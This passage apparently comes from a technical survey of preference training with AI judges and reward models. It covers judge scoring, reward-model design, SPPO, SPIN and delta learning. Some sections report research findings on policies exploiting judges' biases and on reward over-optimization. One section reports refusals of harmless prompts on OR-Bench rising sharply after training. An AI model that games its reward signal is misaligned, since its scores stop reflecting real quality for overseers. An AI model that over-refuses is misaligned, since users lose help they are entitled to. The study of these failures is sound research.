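| Answer B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.70 |

For answer A, the sum is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.20. The expected value separates the two answers, whereas using the judge's most likely digit would give both a 4. If answer A scores 4.6, 4.4 and 4.8 on the other three aspects, its final score is the average of the four, 4.5.

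Lee and colleagues used the same calculation on a scale from 1 to 10 when their judge scored answers directly. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's numerical scores agreed with people more often than its choices between two answers did.

Averaging the possible scores discards some information. If the judge thinks an answer is equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 5, the answer scores 3, the same as one it is sure deserves a 3. The judge also responds with a single token, so it has no room to check a calculation before scoring the answer.

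### What four scores measure

For Apertus, 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters answered about 260,000 prompts. Qwen3-235B scored the 6.2 million answers on four aspects, which took about 25 million calls. The four scores correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.92, so their average is close to a single measure of quality.

Part of this correlation comes from the variety of models. A very small model tends to be both less helpful and less truthful than a very large one. Xu and colleagues removed this effect on another dataset, with answers from 30 models, by adjusting each score:

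$$\tilde s_{a,p,m}=s_{a,p,m}-\bar s_{a,p}-\bar s_{a,m}+\bar s_a$$

The score $s_{a,p,m}$ is for aspect $a$ of model $m$'s answer to prompt $p$. The formula subtracts the average for that prompt and the average for that model, then adds back the overall average for the aspect. The correlations fell from 0.75–0.85 to 0.64–0.75.

The lower figures are more relevant when all the answers come from one policy. At a correlation of 0.7, one aspect accounts for only about half the variation in another. Even so, Xu and colleagues concluded that a single aspect was enough for the online stage of training, in which the judge scores fresh answers as in OAIF. They kept only helpfulness and replaced the judge with Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one node of their cluster; the previous judge needed four. The table shows how often each judge ranked the better answer first on three benchmarks.

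| Judge and aspect | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, helpfulness | 77.5% | 76.1% | 79.3% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, truthfulness | 76.0% | 75.9% | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, helpfulness | 84.0% | 76.5% | 83.3% | 80.9% |

The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether a judge can disregard a polished style. With the older judge, scoring only helpfulness instead of truthfulness would have lowered the score there by 12.5 points. Switching to the newer judge offset that loss, so the simplification was safe with this judge but might not be with another.

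### From scores to pairs

For the offline stage, Xu and colleagues paired the highest-scoring of the 24 answers with the lowest-scoring one. The chosen answers averaged 4.90 and the rejected ones 1.13. Almost any judge could tell such answers apart, so a model with 235 billion parameters may not have been necessary.

The chosen and rejected answers also came mostly from different model families. Qwen models supplied 76% of the chosen answers, including 22% from the judge itself, while three small models from other families supplied 73% of the rejected ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have favoured its own answers. But the larger Qwen models are also among the strongest in the pool, so the percentages alone cannot separate bias from quality. Either way, DPO moves the policy towards whatever distinguishes a large Qwen model from a small model of another family, including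 style.

The 70B Apertus model trained offline on these pairs first, then on its own answers. The 8B model trained only on its own answers, writing 12 for each prompt. This training raised the average score over 37 benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8B model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70B model.

But refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench, which contains many harmless prompts that look unsafe, rose from 7.6% to 79.0% for the 8B model and from 24.7% to 67.6% for the 70B model. Some of these prompts deserve a refusal, but hardly enough to justify such an increase. The judge may have scored refusals too generously, or the safety prompts in the training data may have had too much influence.

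LLM-jp-4, a Japanese family of open models also from October 2026, takes all its answers from the policy. According to *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned model writes four answers to each prompt, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scores them. Most prompts use a helpfulness scale from 1 to 10, and safety prompts use a scale from 1 to 5. The best and worst answers form a pair if they pass three tests:

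- The best answer must score above 6, or above 3 for safety.
- The scores must differ by at least 2 points, or 1 for safety.
- The longer answer must have no more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter one.

If four answers score 9, 7, 7 and 6, the pair made from the best and worst passes the first two tests, with a gap of 3. Scores of 9, 9, 8 and 8 fail because the gap is only 1, and scores of 6, 4, 3 and 2 fail because even the best answer is below the minimum score. The minimum score prevents the policy from learning to prefer a poor answer over a terrible one. The minimum gap removes pairs with similar scores, where the judge is most likely to be wrong. Filtering left 154,561 pairs for the 8B model.

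### What developers gain

The main advantage of a stronger outside judge is that it better distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A model that has learned more facts can detect errors that the policy would repeat, and among judges of the same generation, larger ones agree with people more often.

An outside judge with frozen weights also scores a given answer about the same in every round, whereas the scores from Meta-Rewarding's judge inflated during training. A higher average score from the outside judge therefore means that the answers have changed. It does not prove that they have improved, because the policy may have learned to exploit a weakness in the judge.

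However, a stronger judge is not always more useful. In the last stage of training the 8B Apertus model, a critic wrote advice on how each answer could better follow the project's charter, a published statement of its values. Xu and colleagues tried both Qwen3.6-27B and the Apertus model itself as the critic. The model's win rate on following the charter was 73.2% with its own advice and 67.4% with Qwen's. The researchers still chose Qwen because self-criticism lowered maths performance by about 3%.

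### What it costs

Labels from a model cost less than human labels, but the computing required grows quickly when a judge scores every answer during training. For the 8B Apertus model, judging used a third of the computing nodes in the online stage, even with the smaller judge.

Judges that reason at length require much more compute. In experiments from *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 used up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning to evaluate research plans written by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers treat the result of training directly on Opus's scores as the best possible, but consider this approach impractical for ordinary use. They instead collect written feedback from Opus on fewer plans and give it to Haiku, which then does the routine scoring.

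Developers who use another company's model as the judge also depend on that company's terms. LLM-jp does not use GPT, Claude or Llama models to prepare its training data. Liu and colleagues explain that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their services to develop competing models, while Meta's licences impose naming rules and other conditions. The project accepts only models under open-source licences, so it can use OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but not the company's proprietary models. Developers can also keep the same judge between rounds if they have downloaded its weights, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted judge.

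The policy also learns the judge's stylistic preferences. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026), the judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared short Chinese essays by a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It chose the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs where its verdict did not depend on answer order. After DPO on 240 of these pairs, the model's median essay length fell from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300.

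The median length still fell to 121 when training used only pairs whose lengths differed by 30 characters or less. Qian attributes this to the judge's preference for a conversational style, which tends to be brief. Adding a loss term that keeps the chosen essays probable brought the median back up to 156. The experiment was very small, with one judge and one kind of text, but it shows why balancing lengths within pairs may not remove a length preference.

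Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family, and Song recommends using a judge from a different family. If the test judge shares the labelling judge's preferences, a problem known as preference leakage, the trained model may score higher on the benchmark just because it has learned those preferences.

### Whose improvement is it?

Whether these pipelines count as self-improvement depends partly on who writes the answers.

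| Pipeline | Source of the answers | Labelling judge |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Other models | GPT-4 |
| OAIF | The policy | PaLM 2 Large |
| Tülu 3 | The policy and other models | GPT-4o |
| Apertus 1.5, offline stage | 24 other models | Qwen3-235B |
| Apertus 1.5, online stage | The policy | Qwen3.6-27B |
| LLM-jp-4 | The policy | gpt-oss-120b |

Zephyr and the offline stage of Apertus are closer to distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. In OAIF, LLM-jp-4 and the online stage of Apertus, the policy learns from preferences among its own outputs. This is self-improvement in the broad sense that Yang and colleagues use, but an outside model decides which outputs are better.

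In LLM-jp-4, the judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also written the reasoning and most of the answers used to fine-tune the policy before DPO. It filtered them too, keeping only examples to which it gave full marks on five scales. If Sharma and colleagues are right that AI feedback helps mainly when the judge is stronger than the teacher, using the same model for both left the judging stage relatively little to add.

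Using an outside model as the judge also requires one that is better than the model being trained. A company can have its largest model judge its smaller ones, but it needs another judge for the largest. If that model is also the strongest in the world, the remaining options are people, programs that check answers, and the model itself.

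## Trained reward models as the judge

Using a large model to judge every answer takes a lot of computing power. Developers can instead collect a limited number of judgements, from people or from a large model, and train a smaller model to predict them. This reward model can score any number of new answers, usually with a single pass per answer and without generating text.

### From comparisons to a score

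Most reward models start as ordinary language models. Developers add a final layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. They then train the model on preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry model to turn two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

In the example about boiling an egg, the reward model scored answer A at 1.8, B at 2.1 and C at −1.2. These scores imply that B beats A with a probability of $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57%, and beats C with a probability of $\sigma(3.3)$, or 96%. If A is labeled better than B, the loss is 0.85 and training raises A's score and lowers B's. If C were labeled better than B, the loss would be 3.34 and the gradient on the scores would be about 1.7 times as large.

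This is the DPO loss with an explicit score in place of the implicit reward. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a high score does not mean an answer is good in absolute terms. A single score per answer also cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. People sometimes have such preferences when they weigh several qualities at once.

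### Reading two answers together

PairRM avoids this restriction by taking the prompt and both answers as a single input, which lets it compare the answers directly. *LLM-Blender* (2023) introduced this design. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters. It outputs a relative score $s(y,y')$, and $\sigma(s)$ is the probability that $y$ is better than $y'$. Swapping the order of the answers can change the verdict, as it can with prompted judges.

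To choose a best and a worst answer, developers have to turn these comparisons into a ranking. A common method averages each answer's relative scores against all the answers, counting its comparison with itself as zero. Suppose PairRM gives A a relative score of 1.0 over B, B 1.0 over C, and C 0.5 over A, and that swapping two answers only reverses the score's sign. The averages are 0.17 for A, 0 for B and −0.17 for C, so A becomes the preferred answer and C the rejected one, even though PairRM gives C a 62% chance of beating A in their direct comparison.

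### Weighing several qualities

ArmoRM scores 19 separate qualities and combines them. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) lists honesty, verbosity and safety among them. In outline, the final score is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,r_k(x,y),$$

where $r_k$ is the score for quality $k$ and $g_k(x)$ is its weight, which a small additional network chooses for each prompt. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which might suit a cooking question, the first answer wins by 0.80 to 0.64. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which might suit a question about medicines, it loses by 0.55 to 0.74.

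Adding the 19 scores took little compute. According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), ArmoRM's developers froze an existing Bradley–Terry model based on Llama 3 8B and fitted one linear layer on a CPU.

Scores from different reward models are not on the same scale. *reward-lens* (2026) reports that the typical score difference between two answers is 4 to 10 units for a Skywork reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. A rule such as "drop pairs whose scores differ by less than 1" would drop few pairs scored by the Skywork model and nearly all pairs scored by ArmoRM.

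### Better data in 2025

Liu, Zeng and colleagues went back to the plain Bradley–Terry loss in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, released in July 2025. They trained eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. The table shows how often several reward models ranked the better answer first.

| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench, hard part | JudgeBench |
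|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 67.4% | 55.8% | 59.7% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (8B) | 69.1% | 49.3% | 62.9% |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 73.8% | 54.0% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (0.6B) | 70.9% | 54.8% | 67.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 85.8% | 86.5% | 80.0% |

The older models scored close to chance on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is more polished. The V2 model based on Llama 3.1 8B is competitive with Qwen3.6-27B, the much larger prompted judge from Apertus 1.5. It scored about six points higher than Qwen3.6-27B on that part and four points lower on JudgeBench.

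Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the data. In an early version of the project, an 8B model trained on 290,000 curated pairs outperformed the best open 70B model. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the starting model. Among reward models based on Gemma 2 27B, the variants with modified losses did worse on average than the original.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

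Generative reward models such as DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1 write text before giving a verdict, as a prompted judge does, but they are trained specifically for judging. They can also use extra computing power to judge the same pair repeatedly and take a vote. For the 70B version of J1, a vote over 32 judgements raised accuracy on pairs with a known correct answer only from 72.9% to 73.7%. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Llama 3.1 8B reached 83.4% on the same pairs without writing any text.

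The advantage of reasoning depends on the subject. Liu and colleagues report JudgeBench results for o3-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, at two levels of effort.

| Subject | o3-mini, low effort | o3-mini, high effort | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.0% | 67.5% | 76.6% |
| Reasoning | 69.4% | 89.8% | 75.5% |
| Maths | 83.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Coding | 83.3% | 100% | 78.6% |

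More reasoning effort helped o3-mini most on reasoning and coding, where a judge can check an answer by working through it. It helped less on knowledge questions, since thinking longer rarely supplies a missing fact. The perfect coding score comes from only 42 pairs, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, a developer training a policy to write programs has good reason to pay for a judge that reasons.

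### Building pairs with PairRM

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used PairRM as the judge for three rounds of training. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and used a third in each round. The policy generated five answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores formed the preference pair.

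Their method, SPPO, differs from DPO in how it uses the judgement. For each of the two selected answers, PairRM's comparisons give an estimated probability $\hat P$ of beating the policy's other answers. The loss then pulls the answer's log-probability ratio towards a target:

$$\Bigl(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\bigl(\hat P-\tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr)^2$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round and $\eta$ is a constant. An answer with an 80% chance of winning has a target of $0.3\eta$, while one with a 55% chance has a target of $0.05\eta$. DPO would treat both simply as chosen answers.

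In theory, repeating these updates approaches a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all the rounds and assumes that the model can fit each update exactly. PairRM judges which answers win, so the guarantee does not extend to people's preferences.

| LC win rate | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final length (characters) |
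|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 22.9% | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% | 2,066 |
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| Mistral-7B, identity loss | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |

The Llama 3 result shows that a judge can improve a policy twenty times its size. The identity loss in the last row is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the implicit rewards. All three Mistral runs used PairRM, yet their scores were more than eight points apart, so the judge alone doesn't explain SPPO's score. SPPO's advantage over DPO may also be smaller than the table suggests, because the company Snorkel had trained the same Mistral model with DPO and PairRM and reached 26.4%, 2.1 points behind SPPO.

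Mistral still reached 28.3% when Wu and colleagues calculated $\hat P$ from only the two selected answers instead of all five, so the benefit did not come from estimating $\hat P$ precisely.

Researchers still use PairRM. *S-SPPO* (2026) used it with a modified version of SPPO to bring Llama 3 8B to a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 41.0%, with answers averaging 2,287 characters. The raw win rate rose by 6.7 points over ordinary SPPO but the LC win rate rose by only 2.2, so much of the raw gain may come from longer answers.

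### Training the reward model on the policy's answers

SPPO keeps PairRM fixed throughout, while *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy's answers to improve the reward model. Pace and colleagues first trained a preference model on half of a dataset of human comparisons. For each prompt in the other half, the policy wrote 64 answers, and the preference model picked the best and worst through a tournament. Pace and colleagues then trained a new reward model on equal numbers of the original pairs and these best-and-worst pairs.

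Training the reward model on these artificial pairs raised its accuracy on held-out human comparisons by up to 2.3 percentage points, while doubling the human data typically adds about one point. The artificial pairs have the advantage of coming from the policy whose answers the reward model will later score. The gains were larger when the first preference model was better, and the process adds no new human judgement, so the method mainly extends what that model has already learned to new answers, as DICE does with the implicit reward.

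Pace and colleagues prove that if the preference model's probabilities are never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, then with enough samples the chosen answer is truly better with a probability of at least $1-2\varepsilon$, or 80% when $\varepsilon=0.1$. This condition is demanding because it must hold for every possible pair, including those with the most extreme answers. Picking the best of 64 answers favours those the preference model overrates, so the model's errors are likely to be larger on the selected pairs than on typical ones.

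### When the policy outruns the reward model

A frozen reward model becomes a less reliable judge over time, because it learned from a fixed set of answers while training keeps changing the policy to raise its scores. Eventually, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this without collecting thousands of human judgements. They replaced the human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

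They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. The gold score followed one formula when they kept the best of $n$ answers and another with reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial benefit of optimising and $\beta$ how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the proxy and the method. With invented values of $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.16$, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at 1.0 when $d=2.5$ and falls to 0.64 by $d=4$, the same as at $d=1$. In general, the score returns to zero at twice the peak's distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times that distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the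 result for 60,000.

Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same variance, an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better. Selecting for higher scores is inefficient but never harmful, at least when both quality and noise follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

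Larger proxies and more labels delayed the decline in gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence and worked much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

The Mistral experiments contain a likely case of over-optimization. PairRM ranked the final policy trained with the identity loss above the final SPPO policy, but the identity-loss policy's LC win rate was 8.5 points lower and its answers were about 600 characters longer. Wu and colleagues think this policy exploited PairRM's bias toward longer answers. They argue that SPPO did not over-optimize, because using PairRM to pick the best of 16 answers still raised the SPPO policy's LC win rate by 3.6 points. That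 gain shows PairRM could still distinguish the policy's better answers from its worse ones, but it was smaller than the 5.3 points that picking the best of 16 had added before training.

### What later work found

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting the loss for length did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

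An obvious remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's new answers. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ with a fresh reward model, Gao and colleagues' formula gives a total of

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Bigl(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Bigr)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k,$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ more than with a single reward model. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

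*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining over four rounds, again with a larger reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds of retraining, the score stayed positive, but the improvements flattened after three rounds and some over-optimization remained.

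The reward model did best when trained on the pairs from all the rounds so far. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was also safer than continuing from the latest version, which could not recover once it had over-optimised. Most self-improving methods continue from the latest policy, and many never retrain the judge. The policy in these experiments had only 410 million parameters, so the exact number of useful rounds may not carry over to larger models.

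Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of preference data allows a policy to move. They treat the answers' true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ and prove that the gain is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimization. Each doubling of a large dataset justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence.

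In the experiments, a 70B reward model labelled $M$ pairs, from 600 to 300,000, for proxies with up to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which grows only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so the slow growth is better established than the square root. The theory assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance, so it does not cover a loop that collects new labels as the policy changes, which is where retraining could help most.

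### Where the labels come from

A reward model can be no more independent than the labels it was trained on. The term "reward model" describes how a judge rates answers, but not whose preferences it was trained on.

| Reward model | Source of its preference labels |
|---|---|
| Models trained on UltraFeedback | GPT-4 |
| PairRM | Human-preference datasets, according to Wu and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward (2024) | People, plus automatically selected synthetic data |
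| Skywork-Reward-V2 | People using search engines and language models, several language models, and earlier reward models |

A reward model trained on UltraFeedback is largely a cheaper way of applying GPT-4's judgement, because GPT-4 rated the answers in that dataset. If the reward model and GPT-4 agree about a new pair of answers, that is therefore only weak evidence that they are right.

More than 99% of the pairs in the Skywork-Reward-V2 pool contain prompts or answers that language models wrote. Human annotators checked a small part of the pool, and language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled similar pairs using the human decisions as examples. Later annotators included Qwen3-235B, which was also the first judge for Apertus 1.5. Reward models then helped to filter the rest of the pool.

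People still contributed something that the language models did not. In a test of one round of this process, filtering pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. But the annotators' tools mattered a great deal, and because those tools included language models, even the human labels depend partly on other models. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 for those who could also use search engines, language models and detailed guidelines.

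This also complicates claims that a policy improved without help from a stronger model. Wu and colleagues say that SPPO used no external supervision from GPT-4 or other stronger language models. That is true of the training loop, where PairRM made every judgement, but establishing it for the whole process would require tracing the origin of every label PairRM was trained on.

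## Simple rules that need no judge

Developers can also label a pair without evaluating either answer. They decide in advance to prefer the longer answer, the human-written answer, or the larger model's answer. These labels cost almost nothing. Many are wrong, but they can still be useful because DPO learns from the average difference between chosen and rejected answers, so a rule only has to be right on average.

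### The longer answer wins

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using answer length as the only reward. In simulated comparisons with a fine-tuned baseline, these policies did about as well as policies trained with an ordinary reward model. They also beat a method that picked the longest of eight answers, even when that method's answers were longer, so training on length must have changed the answers in other ways too.

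A second analysis compared rewards only between answers of similar length. On WebGPT, one of the datasets, only 2% of the reward gain from ordinary training remained.

These experiments predate length-controlled scores, so they are better evidence that reward models and tests have a length bias than that length is a useful label.

### Human text over the policy's text

SPIN, a method from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), reuses the human-written answers from ordinary fine-tuning. In every round, it labels the human answer as chosen and an answer from the previous round's policy as rejected.

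Pan and colleagues' formula for what DPO aims at shows where this leads. If $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of human answers and $\pi_t$ is the previous policy, which is also the reference, the target is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_t(y\mid x).$$

Once the policy writes exactly as the humans did, the ratio is 1 for every answer and training changes nothing. The SPIN paper proves that the process settles only at this point, and states that the human data therefore limits how well the model can perform. The rule also becomes less accurate as the policy improves, because it ranks even a careless human answer above a better one from the model.

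### A good prompt against a bad one

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts to create the difference in quality. The same model answers each request twice, once with a prompt that encourages it to follow a principle and once with a prompt that encourages it to violate the principle. For the question about boiling an egg, the two prompts might ask for "a precise, helpful answer" and "a vague, unhelpful answer". The answer to the first prompt counts as the preferred one. A preference model trained on these pairs then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

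Answers generated from opposite prompts differ more than answers sampled from the same prompt, so the labels should contain fewer errors. RLCD outperformed ordinary AI feedback on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines when models of 7 and 30 billion parameters generated the pairs.

However, a model can misunderstand its instructions or happen to write a good answer to the bad prompt. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises this objection and also has the model score the answers, which reintroduces a judge.

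### The larger model's answer wins

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used two models of different sizes from the same family. For each of about 265,000 prompts, they labeled the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected. The only outside information in the labels is that the larger model is generally better.

They tested the rule on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the seed model for Tülu 3, and compared the results with those from the original GPT-4o-labelled pairs.

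| Pairs used for DPO | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, relabelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 | 40.6 | 83.9 | 29.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 32.8 |

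Data from the best pair of small models matched the Tülu 3 data. Its 0.4-point lead comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2, and the policies trained on the two datasets both average 66.1 on the other ten benchmarks. Generating the answers took about 6% as much computing power as it did for the Tülu 3 data, and the rule avoided roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o labelling costs. With a second seed model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, training on the rule's pairs gave a score of 55.0, compared with 54.8 for training on that model's original judged pairs.

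Geng and colleagues describe the small models as weak supervisors, but this is only partly true of Qwen 2.5 3B. Its average of 57.5 is close to Tülu's 57.2, and its MATH score of 63.1 is twice Tülu's. The GSM8K results are more convincing because Llama 3.2 3B solves 75.7% of those problems, slightly fewer than Tülu, yet training Tülu to prefer its answers to those of Llama 3.2 1B raised Tülu's score to 81.5%. In *Research in the Wild*, a talk about the method, Geng and Lambert (2026) report that fine-tuning Tülu directly on the 3B model's answers lowered Tülu's score to 70.3%.

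### Learning from the difference

The delta learning hypothesis is that the difference in quality between two answers can improve a policy even when neither answer is better than what the policy already writes. Geng and colleagues showed this effect in a small experiment by training Llama 3.2 3B, which normally writes 5.9 bold section headings per answer, on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
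|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between preferred and rejected answers. This took the model far past the examples, until it made nearly every word a heading.

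Pan and colleagues' formula predicts such overshooting. Suppose a larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers, a smaller model in 30%, and the policy in 50%. With $\beta=1$, and if the answers differ in no other way, training multiplies the share of answers with bullet points by 0.9/0.3 = 3 and the share without them by 0.1/0.7 = 0.14. After rescaling, the policy uses bullet points in 95% of its answers, more often than the larger model. Smaller values of $\beta$ raise this share further. Overshooting is useful if the models differ in accuracy, but it also happens with any other habit that distinguishes them.

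### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues also built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model from 1 to 5. The trained policy's average rose with the gap between the two models' scores until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 pairs followed the same pattern.

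Improving the chosen answers helped until they were as good as the policy's own, but made little difference beyond that. This limits Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. It also helps explain why pairs whose chosen answers averaged scores of 3.98 (Qwen 3B) and 4.44 (Tülu 3) produced equally good policies.

Pairs from larger models can make the policy worse. After training on 72B-over-32B or 72B-over-14B pairs, the policy scored below the seed model, and both the chosen and the rejected answers had become less probable. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both answers are much better than the policy's own, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behaviour. Noisy labels may also contribute, since a 32B model will often write the better answer if its average quality is close to the 72B model's.

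### Relabelling the same pairs with GPT-4o

To test the rule directly, Geng and colleagues kept the Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers and had GPT-4o choose between them. Its choices matched the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule.

This difference also comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2, where the relabelled pairs led to a score of 29.9 and the size rule to 36.1. On the other ten benchmarks, the relabelled pairs led to an average of 66.2 and the size rule to 66.1. GPT-4o's labels did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions (62.4 against 57.7), and worse on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard (66.5 against 69.4).

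The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o favoured longer answers, and that the benchmark's length correction then penalised the policy for writing them. GPT-4o's labels plausibly made the answers longer, but the length correction doesn't easily explain a six-point drop, since asking models for more detail raised their length-controlled scores in Dubois and colleagues' tests. The drop may therefore reflect a real difference in how the two policies write, or the regression may have overcorrected. Comparing the raw win rates would help distinguish these explanations.

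### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a direction $\theta$ in $d$-dimensional space. Each input is a random point. Its correct label is 1 if it lies on the positive side of a plane perpendicular to the ideal direction $\theta^*$, and 0 otherwise. A model assigns labels the same way, using $\theta$ instead of $\theta^*$. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, the model's accuracy is $1-\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$.

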